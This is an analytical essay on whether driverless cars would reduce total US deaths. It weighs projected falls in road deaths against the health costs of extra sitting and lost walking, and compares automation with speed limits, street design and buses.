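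The effect of an hour's sitting depends on what it replaces. Statisticians estimate this with *isotemporal substitution*, which holds the length of the day fixed and swaps one activity for another. *All-cause mortality effects of replacing sedentary time with physical activity and sleeping* applied the method to 201,129 Australians aged 45 and over. Replacing an hour of sitting with standing was associated with a 5 percent lower death rate, and replacing it with walking was associated with a 14 percent lower one. The sitting in an extra hour of car travel therefore probably does no harm if it replaces an hour on the sofa, but it may do harm if it replaces an hour in the garden.

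Exercise offsets some of the risk from sitting, though studies differ on how much. Among NIH-AARP members who exercised for more than seven hours a week, those who watched the most television still died at 1.47 times the rate of those who watched the least, compared with 1.61 times in the whole group. The NHANES study found no excess risk from sitting among its most active participants. Both results could be right, because the most active NHANES participants moved for nearly six hours a day, which leaves much less time to sit than an hour of daily exercise does.

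A minute of exercise affects the risk of death far more than a minute of sitting. Ding and colleagues estimate that if everyone except the most active people did five more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, it might prevent 10 percent of deaths, more than if people sat for half an hour less. If that is right, giving up a short walk to the bus stop could raise someone's risk more than sitting for an extra half-hour.

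The benefit of physical activity also seems to fade when people stop. *Physical activity trajectories and accumulation over adulthood*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that people who went from inactive to active had a 22 percent lower risk of death than those who stayed inactive. Those who went from active to inactive did not have a clearly lower risk than people who had never been active, though some may have stopped because they were becoming ill.

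### Whether sitting causes the deaths

Illness makes people sit more, so sitting can be linked to death even if it is harmless. *Leisure-time physical activity, daily sitting time, and risk of mortality* shows how strong this effect might be. Among people with heart disease, those who exercised enough and sat for under six hours a day died at about a quarter of the rate of inactive patients who sat for eight or more. The researchers left out deaths in the first year, but many patients who are too sick to exercise or stay on their feet live longer than that. Unmeasured mobility problems could also have influenced the results of the pooled study, according to The Lancet's release.

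Self-reported hours are another weakness. UK Biobank members reported 4.7 hours a day of television, computer use and driving combined, less than half of what the sensors recorded in the pooled cohorts. Part of the gap is sitting at work, which the questions left out. Random errors in people's answers usually make a link look weaker than it is, so questionnaires may understate the effect of sitting. Sensors avoid that problem, but their data don't show whether the wearer is driving, watching television or working at a desk.

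People who sit a lot also differ from others in wealth and education. In *Accelerometry-measured prolonged and interrupted sedentary behavior and cancer incidence and mortality*, a study of 91,292 UK Biobank members, the most sedentary quarter were four years older than the least sedentary quarter and lived in somewhat poorer areas, but had more education. People who sit a lot therefore include both office workers and people who are poor or unwell, and adjusting for income may not fully separate these groups.

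Hamer, Ding and colleagues (2020) used accidental deaths to test for confounding in the link between watching television and dying from heart disease. Television can hardly cause most accidents, so if heavy viewers also die more often in accidents, something else about them is probably responsible. Among 479,658 UK Biobank members, each extra daily hour of television was associated with a 30 percent higher rate of death from heart disease and a 15 percent higher rate of accidental death. After adjustment for smoking, diet, education and other factors, the increases fell to 9 and 6 percent. Hamer and colleagues concluded that confounding probably drives the link with heart disease.

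If the 6 percent is entirely leftover confounding, and the same confounding affects heart disease, television itself accounts for an increase of only about 3 percent an hour (1.09 ÷ 1.06 = 1.03). But the 6 percent is based on just 214 accidental deaths, so the true figure could be anything from slightly below zero to 15 percent. Accidents are also an imperfect test of confounding, since sitting may weaken people's legs and make them more likely to die in a fall.

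Genetic evidence, however, suggests that watching television does raise the risk of heart disease. Parents pass on gene variants at random, so variants that incline people to watch more television should be mostly unrelated to income or earlier illness. In *Genome-wide association studies and Mendelian randomization analyses for leisure sedentary behaviours*, van de Vegte, Said and colleagues (2020) used such variants as a stand-in for television watching. They estimated that an extra 1.5 hours a day raises the odds of coronary artery disease by 44 percent, with an interval of 25 to 66 percent.

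This is good evidence against the idea that illness alone explains the link, but the variants overlap with those for education and body weight. If a variant also affects the heart through schooling or appetite, the method overestimates the effect of watching television. Adjusting for body mass index lowered the estimate to 28 percent, but this may exclude some of the real harm, because sitting could itself cause weight gain.

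Sitting probably has a moderate effect on deaths, but the published fractions of deaths attributed to it are better read as upper estimates than as counts. The evidence for exercise is stronger because researchers can directly observe some of its benefits, such as lower blood pressure and less inflammation.

### Why driving may differ from television

In the genetic study, an hour at a computer was not as harmful as an hour of television, which suggests that sitting still isn't the whole problem. The estimate for leisure computer use was towards less heart disease, though chance could explain it. Van de Vegte and colleagues suggest that people watching television take fewer breaks, use less energy and snack differently.

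The direct evidence on driving is weak. In the same study, people who drove more had slightly more heart disease, but the link disappeared after adjustment for other risk factors. The genetic estimate for driving was high, at 2.65 times the odds, but it relied on only four variants and changed direction in some checks. Among people who already had heart disease, *Metabolomic signatures connect and mediate sedentary time-driven mortality risk* linked more television to more deaths and, weakly, more driving to fewer deaths. People well enough to drive are probably healthier than those who have stopped, so that result doesn't show that driving protects people.

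Surveys find that people who spend a long time in cars are less healthy. Sugiyama, Wijndaele and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse associations of car time with markers of cardio-metabolic risk*, measured 2,800 Australians. On average, those who spent more than an hour a day in cars had a body mass index 0.8 higher than those who spent 15 minutes or less, and waists 1.5 cm larger, but similar blood pressure. The survey measured everyone once, so it can't show whether the car time or the extra weight came first. Heavier people may avoid public transport, and some people live where they have to drive.

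Sugiyama and colleagues put driving at 2.0 METs and sitting quietly at 1.0. The usual limit for sedentary behaviour is 1.5 METs, so driving is not strictly sedentary, but riding in a driverless car would be. Switching to driverless cars could therefore turn a lightly active hour into a sedentary one even if nobody travelled any further. It is unknown whether such a small difference in energy use affects health.

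Relying on cars may harm health mostly by replacing walking. *Using alternatives to the car* (Panter, Mytton and colleagues, 2018) compared UK Biobank members who travelled only by car with those who walked, cycled or took public transport at least some of the time. Among regular commuters, the more active group had a 30 percent lower rate of death from heart disease and stroke, after adjustment for income, other exercise and health, but their overall death rate was not clearly lower. Among people who didn't commute regularly, the more active group had an 8 percent lower rate of death from all causes. Panter and colleagues accept that income, illness or some other difference between the groups may still inflate these figures.

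### When Americans drove less

When Americans drove less after 2003, they did not spend the freed time walking. *Trends in Automobile Travel, Motor Vehicle Fatalities, and Physical Activity* (McDonald, 2017, American Journal of Preventive Medicine) combined data from the American Time Use Survey and the federal register of fatal crashes for adults aged 20 to 59.

| Change from 2003 to 2014 | All adults aged 20–59 | Men aged 20–29 |
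|---|---|---|
| Car travel per day | 9.2 minutes less | 21.7 minutes less |
| Vehicle occupant deaths per 100,000 people | 5.8 fewer | 15.3 fewer |

Physical activity, meaning active travel, sport and exercise, did not change significantly. In *Less driving linked to a decrease in roadway fatalities* (Medical Xpress, 2017), McDonald explains that people were going to fewer places rather than switching to buses, bicycles or walking. Petrol was expensive, many people were out of work, and technology had made some in-person meetings unnecessary.

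Most of the fall in deaths came from the fall in travel. For young men, deaths per minute of car travel dropped by only about 11 percent, from 10.9 to 9.7, and the two intervals overlap. (The abstract gives these as deaths per million minutes, but that would mean more than 600 deaths per million hours, so the unit is presumably a billion minutes.)

The study is a useful warning against assuming people will exercise in any time they save. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because a recession reduced both driving and people's reasons to go out, whereas driverless cars would make travel easier. Opposite changes can also cancel out in a national average, and the measure left out light activity such as housework and shopping.

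### Chauffeurs as a stand-in for driverless cars

Very few households own a car that can drive itself without supervision, so researchers have given people human chauffeurs instead. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave 43 car-owning households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Most had the chauffeur for one week, and nine had one for two weeks. The households used their own cars, paid for fuel and parking, and could send the chauffeur out alone on errands. A phone app and trackers in the cars recorded the households' travel before, during and after the chauffeur period.

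Most earlier forecasts came from surveys about hypothetical self-driving cars or from computer models. A typical model assumes that people mind travel time less when they don't have to drive, then calculates how much farther they would travel. The table compares the changes that Harb and colleagues measured with the range of forecasts in the earlier work they cite.

| | Change with a chauffeur, measured | Change with driverless cars, modelled or from surveys |
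|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-miles | +60% | +1% to +79% |
| Vehicle trips | +39% | +3% to +45% |
| Average trip length | +14% | +3% to +47% |
| Public transport's share of trips | −70% | −9% to −70% |
| Walking's share of trips | −10%, could be chance | −21% |

Cycling also fell, by 38 percent. About half of the extra vehicle-miles came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, which added traffic but no sitting time for the household. Excluding those trips, vehicle-miles rose by 33 percent and total miles by all kinds of transport rose by 21 percent. The number of trips people made hardly changed, so the increase in total miles came mostly from longer trips.

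If someone who travels for an hour a day went 21 percent further at the same speed, they would sit for about 12 more minutes a day. That would probably do little harm if the extra time replaced watching television. If it replaced light activity, the larger NHANES sensor study implies that a less active adult's death rate would be about 4 percent higher, assuming the link is causal. The increase in sitting may not last, though, if people keep to their usual hour or so of travel a day.

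Walking fell by 10 percent on average, but this average combines large decreases in some households with large increases in others. In 58 percent of households, people walked fewer miles, with an average drop of 42 percent, and in 28 percent they walked more. The households that cut back had previously walked about eight miles a week, twice as much as those that increased. They therefore lost around 3.4 miles a week, or roughly five minutes of walking a day for each of two adults. Ding and colleagues' estimates suggest that a change of that size can matter, though less for people who already walk a good deal.

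The experiment could overstate or understate how much driverless cars would increase travel. About a third of participants said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week, and leaving out trips that began or ended outside the region lowers the increase in vehicle-miles from 60 to 44 percent. However, 70 percent said they would have used a real driverless car more, partly because about half felt uneasy with a stranger present. Participants also may not represent the region, since two-thirds said they couldn't wait for such cars and 88 percent had a degree, compared with 29 percent of the population. A week or two is also too short for anyone to sell a second car or move further from work, which could affect physical activity more than any single trip.

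### What robotaxis have changed so far

Driverless taxis (robotaxis) are still too rare to affect national habits. More than nine in ten US adults had never taken a driverless ride by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

Mileage data for Waymo, the largest self-driving fleet, are public in California. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles and 13.8 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025. About 54 percent of the miles had a passenger on board, close to the half suggested by the share of Waymo cars in crashes that were empty. Human-driven services such as Uber and Lyft also run empty for more than 40 percent of their miles, according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites.

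The average robotaxi ride is about 3.4 miles, calculated by dividing the miles driven with passengers by the number of trips. Few people would walk that far, but many could cycle it or walk to a bus. The state's data don't show what passengers would have done without the robotaxi, so the effect of robotaxis on their physical activity is unmeasured.

The nearest evidence comes from human-driven ride-hailing. 48 Hills (2024), a San Francisco news site, reports that in a California study tracking 9,600 people, more than half of ride-hailing trips either replaced public transport, walking, cycling or car-sharing, or would not otherwise have happened. Trips that would not have happened made up 5.8 percent, and public transport was the option people most often gave up. If robotaxis attract the same kinds of trips, people will walk less to and from stops.

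Early robotaxi passengers may be replacing Uber trips. The data company YipitData found that 268 people who began using Waymo in late 2025 had taken 72 percent more Uber trips in the first half of that year than other Uber customers. Someone who switches from Uber to Waymo sits for just as long. The effect on physical activity could grow if fares fall enough for bus riders to switch.

### How driverless cars could make people more active

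A driverless car gives its passengers time to work or rest. In the chauffeur experiment, 75 percent of participants thought their travel would be more productive in such a car, and 91 percent thought they would get more done in a week if it ran errands for them. Someone who answers emails on the way home could then go for a run. But when Americans gained nine minutes a day from driving less after 2003, they did not spend that time on exercise. People would also miss the walk round the shop if the car collected their shopping.

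Driverless cars might encourage walking by making streets safer. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where they operate, and parents might let children walk to school if they trusted every car to stop. The chauffeur experiment could not detect this effect because it changed only one car per household and left the streets as dangerous as before. The effect is plausible but has not been measured, and extra traffic from empty cars could counteract it.

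The measured benefits are clearest for people who can't drive or don't like to. With a chauffeur, older participants more than doubled their vehicle-miles and made 74 percent more trips at night. One person whose disability prevented driving had travelled about 200 miles a week by public transport. The chauffeur cut this person's commute from an hour to half an hour, and their social travel rose from 74 to 156 miles a week. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, argues that driverless taxis could improve access, at least in some senses.

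Harb and colleagues describe this as a more active life, but they recorded trips, not exercise. An older person who visits friends or a museum instead of sitting at home probably does some walking. In the larger NHANES sensor study, less active adults who replaced an hour of sitting with light activity had an 18 percent lower death rate. The person with the disability may have lost some exercise, because with a chauffeur coming to the door they no longer had to get to the bus stop. A driverless car could make a housebound person more active and a regular bus passenger less so, even if both travel further than before.

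## How total deaths would change if driving became safer

If US road deaths fell by 80 percent from their 2024 level and nothing else changed, falls would rise from 24 to 29 percent of accidental deaths without one more person dying in a fall. The 41,241 traffic deaths that the CDC counted would drop to about 8,200, and the total for all accidents would drop from 197,449 to about 164,500. The same 48,308 fatal falls would then make up more of a smaller total:

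new share = old share ÷ (1 − traffic's share × reduction in traffic deaths)

24.5% ÷ (1 − 20.9% × 80%) = 29.4%

Poisoning's share would rise from 38 to 46 percent by the same arithmetic. Neither increase would mean that the risk itself had grown. The death rate from falls, for example, would still be 14.2 per 100,000 people.

The number of deaths can also rise while the risk of dying falls. According to provisional figures from Ahmad and colleagues, about 22,000 more Americans died in 2025 than in 2024, yet the age-adjusted death rate fell by 4.6 percent to the lowest on record. Part of that fall may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates the population, but an ageing country can easily have more deaths even as the risk of dying falls at every age.

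In 2026 the doctors Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol organised an open letter urging governments to clear a path for driverless cars, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). The letter's text on Doximity, a website for doctors, attributes nearly half of all deaths between the ages of 16 and 24 to crashes. In the CDC's figures for ages 15 to 24, traffic deaths account for 6,732 of 29,953 deaths from all causes, or 22 percent. "Nearly half" might be the share of accidental deaths rather than of all deaths.

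### A model of road deaths

A simple model combines the amount of travel with the safety of each mile:

road deaths = current deaths × (1 + growth in travel) × (1 − automated share × reduction per mile)

The automated share is the part of all vehicle-miles that driverless cars cover. Suppose travel grows by 10 percent, driverless cars cover half of it, and each of their miles is 80 percent less deadly than a human-driven one:

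41,241 × 1.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 27,200

About 14,000 fewer people would die on the roads each year. Other assumptions give very different totals.

| Growth in travel | Automated share | Reduction per mile | Road deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 8,200 |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 27,200 |
| 23% | 50% | 80% | 30,500 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 41,700 |
| 30% | 100% | 20% | 42,900 |

The third row assumes that everyone who switches to driverless cars travels 60 percent further by car, as the households with chauffeurs did in California. Driverless cars would then make up half of all miles after replacing only 38 percent of the old ones, and total travel would grow by 23 percent. In the fourth row, nearly all the automated miles are new, so the cars add a little danger and replace hardly any human driving. The last row uses an example from *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer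 Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), where cars that are 20 percent safer still raise the number of crashes by 4 percent because people travel so much more.

In the main scenario, travel would have to grow by 67 percent before road deaths returned to their 2024 level. *Automated vehicles and sustainability when considering rebound effects* (Letmathe and Paegert, 2025) added up environmental, social and time costs in Germany and found that traffic could grow by only 34 to 47 percent before overall conditions became worse than today's.

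The model leaves out how automated and human-driven cars affect each other. It assumes the same 80 percent reduction whether a driverless car is surrounded by human drivers or by other driverless cars. But The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* points out that most of Waymo's crashes so far have been other drivers' fault. With fewer human drivers, there would be fewer such crashes, and the people still driving would also face fewer dangerous mistakes by others. The model may therefore overstate deaths when the share of automated cars is high.

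Other omissions could make the estimate too optimistic. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* cites research in which automated cars crashed more often than human-driven ones at dawn or dusk and while turning, so the reduction may not hold in all conditions. The 80 percent figure is similar to Waymo's result for injury crashes on city streets, but nobody has shown an equal reduction in deaths. Human driving is also getting safer without automation. If it has improved further by the time driverless cars cover half of all miles, there will be fewer deaths for them to prevent.

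### The rise in other deaths that would cancel the gain

Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, count 3,072,666 deaths from all causes. Subtracting the traffic deaths leaves 3,031,425, so the break-even point for the main scenario is:

14,000 ÷ 3,031,425 = 0.46%

If deaths from all other causes rose by about half of one percent, or about 14,000, they would offset the lives saved by safer driving. Such a rise would be hard to notice in national statistics. Heart disease alone killed about 11,200 more people in 2025 than in 2024.

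The amount of extra sitting that would cause that many deaths depends on how harmful sitting is. For a strong effect, the table below uses the estimate by Ding and colleagues that deaths would fall by 7.3 percent if most adults sat for half an hour less a day, and assumes that sitting for half an hour more would raise deaths by the same percentage. For a weak effect, it assumes that each extra daily hour of sitting raises heart disease deaths by 3 percent, the increase found for television viewing after correcting for confounding, and that sitting causes no other deaths.

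*Physical activity and life expectancy* (Veerman, Tarp and colleagues, 2024) provides the figures for walking. It sorted Americans over 40 into four equal groups by how much they moved, as measured by sensors, and took the groups' death rates from a meta-analysis of eight cohort studies. People in the second-lowest group did the equivalent of 28.5 more minutes of walking a day than the least active, and died at 0.54 times their rate. The second-most active group died at 0.41 times the rate of the least active. The most active group did the equivalent of another 55 minutes of walking a day, and died at 0.34 times the rate of the least active. Losing one minute of daily walking would therefore raise the death rate by about 2.2 percent at the inactive end (the strong effect) and 0.34 percent at the active end (the weak effect).

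| Daily change per adult that would cancel the gain | Strong effect | Weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sitting, counting deaths | 2 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Extra sitting, counting years of life | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Lost walking, counting deaths | 13 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Lost walking, counting years of life | 40 seconds | 4 minutes |

These times illustrate scale and are not a forecast. They are based on the assumptions that every adult changes by the same amount and that the links with death are entirely causal. If sitting itself is harmless, more sitting would not cancel the gain from safer driving.

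If travel grew by 10 percent, as in the scenario, someone who now travels for an hour a day would spend up to six more minutes a day in a seat. If that time did not replace other sitting, it would cause about three times as many deaths as the safer cars prevented under the strong estimate of the harm from sitting, and about a seventh as many under the weak estimate.

The walking times are so short that they cast doubt on the estimates behind them. It is hard to believe that a half-hour walk nearly halves the death rate of inactive people. It is much more likely that many of them were inactive because they were ill. The meta-analysis adjusted for existing illness, but Veerman and colleagues accept that some of the effect of illness may remain. If only a tenth of the weak effect is real, adults would have to walk about 14 minutes less a day to cancel out the deaths avoided by safer driving.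 The chauffeur experiment suggests they would lose much less than that, since even the households that cut back on walking gave up only about five minutes per adult.

If walking prevents deaths at roughly these rates, a city that got its residents to walk a few more minutes each day could save as many lives as the half-automated traffic in the main scenario.

### Counting years of life

Thompson notes in *Self-Driving Cars Are Miracle Drugs* that prostate cancer, breast cancer, influenza and Parkinson's disease each kill about 40,000 Americans a year, roughly as many as die on the roads. The comparison is fair as a count of deaths, but it probably understates the years of life lost on the roads, because road victims lose an average of 36 years each, while Parkinson's disease and prostate cancer mostly kill old people.

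The 14,000 deaths avoided in the main scenario would save about 504,000 years of life, at 36 years each. Deaths from inactivity would mostly happen later in life. Americans who died at 45 or over in 2024 lost an average of about 12 years each. This estimate uses Xu and colleagues' deaths by age and assumes 16 years of remaining life at 70, 9.6 at 80 and 4.5 at 90. About 41,000 extra deaths in that age group would therefore cancel the years saved on the roads. That is a rise of about 1.35 percent in deaths from other causes, nearly three times the break-even point for a plain count of deaths. The break-even point could be higher still, because people who die of inactivity may already be frailer than others of their age.

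For one person, however, the exercise lost by switching to a driverless car can matter more than the danger of the ride. Suppose a commuter replaces the bus with a 20-minute ride in a driverless car and no longer walks ten minutes to the stop. At the average risk for people in ordinary cars, a ride of that length shortens life expectancy by a little over a minute, and a safer car would shorten it by less. Veerman and colleagues estimate that an hour of walking adds 376 minutes of life for the least active quarter of Americans over 40, but just under an hour for someone moving from the third quarter to the most active. By these estimates, losing the walk would shorten the commuter's life expectancy by between 10 minutes and an hour. Even if the true effect were a tenth of the smaller figure, the lost walk would matter about as much as the danger of the ride.

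### Life expectancy and competing risks

Someone who survives a crash because the car was safer will later die of something else. Demographers call these other causes *competing risks* and account for them using a life table.

A simplified version needs only Xu and colleagues' death rate for each age group. If the rate in a group is *m* per year, the share of people who survive ten years in it is e^(−10*m*). Repeating this for each age group from birth gives a life expectancy of 79.1 years, close to the official 79.0. Subtracting the traffic death rate from *m* at each age shows what would happen if nobody died on the roads.

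| | At 2024 death rates | With no traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at 25, of 100,000 born | 98,540 | 98,720 |
| Alive at 45 | 95,260 | 95,710 |
| Alive at 65 | 84,100 | 84,710 |
| Alive at 85 | 45,980 | 46,460 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 79.1 years | 79.4 years |

At 2024 rates, about 950 of the 100,000 would die in traffic over their lifetimes. Preventing these deaths, nearly 1 percent of the group's total, would lengthen its average life by only about 0.4 percent, or four months, because each person saved would gain about 36 years rather than a whole lifetime. Of every 100 people saved at age 20, about 15 would still die before 65. The calculation assumes that the people saved would have the same death rates as everyone else, which probably understates the rates for heavy drinkers who crash.

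In the main scenario, which removes about a third of traffic deaths, life expectancy would rise by about six weeks. Official life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, as deaths from accidents, COVID-19, heart disease, cancer and homicide declined. Veerman and colleagues estimate a gain of 5.3 years if all Americans over 40 were as active as the most active quarter, though this would require an enormous change in habits and assumes that inactivity causes the whole difference in death rates between more and less active people.

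Competing risks also mean that the drop of 14,000 deaths a year would be temporary. The people saved in the first years would begin to die of heart disease and cancer. If the number of births stayed constant, annual deaths would eventually return to their old level, in a somewhat larger and older population. With no traffic deaths at all, about 1 percent more people would reach 85, so fatal falls would rise by about 1 percent even though nobody had become more likely to fall.

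### Projections for the next ten years

The most careful recent projection is a research letter published in JAMA Surgery in December 2025. Howe (2026) interviewed its lead researcher, the neurosurgery resident Armaan Malhotra, in *Toronto researchers explore whether fully automated vehicles could reduce traffic injuries*. Malhotra's team forecast US road injuries from federal data for 2009 to 2023, then tested different rates of self-driving car adoption with injury reductions of 50 and 80 percent. The 80 percent figure came from Waymo's own figures.

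According to Byford's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*, driverless cars would prevent about 67,000 injuries over a decade in the least optimistic scenario, in which they cover 1 percent of all miles and halve the risk of injury. In the most optimistic scenario, they cover 10 percent of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80 percent, preventing more than a million injuries. Even then, the injury total would fall within the uncertainty range of the forecast without driverless cars, so it might not be possible to tell from the statistics whether the cars had helped. Malhotra told Howe that the optimistic scenario would need an aggressive rollout, and that most of the data on driverless cars come from big cities.

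The letter projects only injuries. If deaths fell in the same proportion, self-driving cars that drove 10 percent of miles and reduced deaths on those miles by 80 percent would prevent about 3,300 deaths a year by 2035. The low scenario would prevent about 200. Prof G Media claims that an "entirely Waymo'd world" would save more than 33,000 American lives a year, or about 80 percent of all traffic deaths. When a reader objected that the evidence concerned injury crashes in a few cities, the writer agreed and described the figure as rough arithmetic. It may be a reasonable guess about a distant future, but it doesn't indicate when the benefit would arrive.

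Waymo's cars currently drive too few miles to have much effect on total deaths. They cover about 17 million miles a month, which at the national rate would kill two or three people a year, so even an 80 percent reduction would save only about two lives a year. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars in 2026. Covering a tenth of US miles would take about 5 million cars, each driving as many miles as Waymo's do now. The magazine also cites an S&P Global Mobility forecast that autonomous vehicles will make up only 0.5 percent of the US light vehicle market in 2035, or about 85,000 vehicles. That forecast may prove too low, since Waymo's total mileage grew more than fivefold in the 18 months to June 2026, but reaching a tenth of all miles by 2035 would require very fast growth for another nine years.

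Projections also depend on guesses about how well the technology will work and how much people will use it. Few popular claims about driverless cars come with a test of how much these guesses affect the result. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Safety Benefits of ADAS* (2023), an older forecast for driver assistance, included such a test. It changed each of its assumptions by up to 50 percent and recalculated the deaths prevented.

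### Speed limits, street design and buses

Other rich countries have cut road deaths without driverless cars. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, a CDC study, found that the US road death rate rose by 22.5 percent between 2013 and 2022, from 10.41 to 12.76 per 100,000 people. In 27 other high-income countries, it fell by a median of 19.4 percent. If the US rate had fallen by that much, about 15,000 fewer Americans would have died on the roads in 2022. That is slightly more than the number of lives saved in the main scenario, where half of all travel is automated.

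Under Vision Zero, a policy that makes road designers share responsibility for crashes with drivers, Sweden's traffic death rate fell from 6.5 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 2.8 in 2015, according to Stanford Law School's *Future Traffic Safety in the Bay Area*. At Sweden's 2015 rate, the United States would have had about 9,500 traffic deaths in 2024, not far above the 8,200 it would have if every car were driverless and 80 percent safer. Both comparisons show that very low death rates are possible with human drivers, but neither isolates the effect of policy, because cars also became safer over those 20 years and countries differ in how far and how fast people drive.

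*Selling AI*, a 2019 article by Diane Bailey and Ingrid Erickson in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the promise of driverless cars distracts people from other road safety measures. It cites statements from Tesla, General Motors and Waymo that invoked the 1.25 million people killed on the world's roads each year, as if the cars would work equally well in countries with few lane markings and chaotic traffic. Seat belts, airbags, drink-driving laws and better roads had already brought US deaths down from their 1972 peak. Bailey and Erickson favour the Safe System approach, which accepts that people will make mistakes and designs roads so that those mistakes seldom kill. A roundabout, for instance, slows cars and makes them meet at shallow angles. They report that Minnesota, an early adopter, cut its road deaths by 40 percent in ten years, and that fatal crash rates fell by 100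 percent at junctions where Maryland installed roundabouts.

Some of this evidence is weak. Few junctions have many fatal crashes, so a drop to zero at a handful of them could be partly luck. Bailey and Erickson also thought the rise in US deaths after 2011 might be normal variation, but according to the CDC, the death rate in 2022 was well above its 2013 level. That makes the problem more urgent than they thought, though it also supports their view that the country had neglected measures that were working elsewhere.

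*AVs and Safety* (2019), a reply in Issues in Science and Technology from a University of Michigan researcher, agrees that driverless cars are not the only solution to road deaths but expects them to be a major part of one. Even if they saved only half the lives their advocates promise, many people would think that more than enough to justify using them. The reply suggests combining driverless cars with other approaches by asking what conditions the cars need, including changes to roads.

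The dispute resumed in 2026, after Waymo had published good results. Zipper argues that governments should choose the most cost-effective way to reduce deaths. He recommends speed cameras, narrower lanes, smaller SUVs and devices that stop drivers from speeding, and fears that politicians will use driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular decisions. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that cost-effectiveness is a test for public spending, but Waymo costs taxpayers nothing and a city only has to avoid banning it. The article also supports bike lanes and speed cameras, and presents them as compatible with driverless cars.

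The reply is convincing about money, at least while private companies pay for the cars and the roads need no expensive changes, but it doesn't settle whether politicians will delay other safety measures. Neither Zipper nor Bailey and Erickson give an example of a government that dropped a safety measure because it expected driverless cars to do the job, and the doctors' open letter explicitly calls for continued investment in speed enforcement, safer roads and public transport. But postponing a safety measure for ten years could lead to more deaths than driverless cars would prevent in that time. In the most optimistic JAMA Surgery scenario, if deaths fell in line with injuries and adoption grew steadily, driverless cars would prevent about 16,500 deaths in ten years. A measure that cut road deaths by 5 percent from the first year would prevent about 20,600.

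Some of the alternatives are also slow. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told The New Republic that a rule requiring automatic emergency braking or built-in breathalysers in new cars would take about 25 years to reach the whole fleet. Lower speed limits, cameras and redesigned junctions, however, affect old cars as soon as they are in place.

Combined safety measures save fewer lives than the sum of their separate effects, because some of them prevent the same deaths. *Assessing the economic cost of road traffic crashes in Saudi Arabia* estimates that fully enforcing speed limits there would save 191 lives a year, seat belt laws 351 and graduated licences for new drivers 92. These add up to 634, but the study estimates that all three together would save 610. In the main scenario of the US model, automation alone multiplies deaths by 0.66, bringing them to 27,200. If safer streets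 and speeds also cut the risk by 19.4 percent, the median fall in the other rich countries, deaths would drop to about 21,900.

Public transport can reduce both crash deaths and inactivity. Bus passengers die at about a twentieth of the rate of people in cars over the same distance, according to Goodall's figures. If a tenth of car travel moved to buses, roughly 2,200 fewer people would die each year in cars, other passenger vehicles and buses combined. The new bus passengers would also walk to and from their stops.
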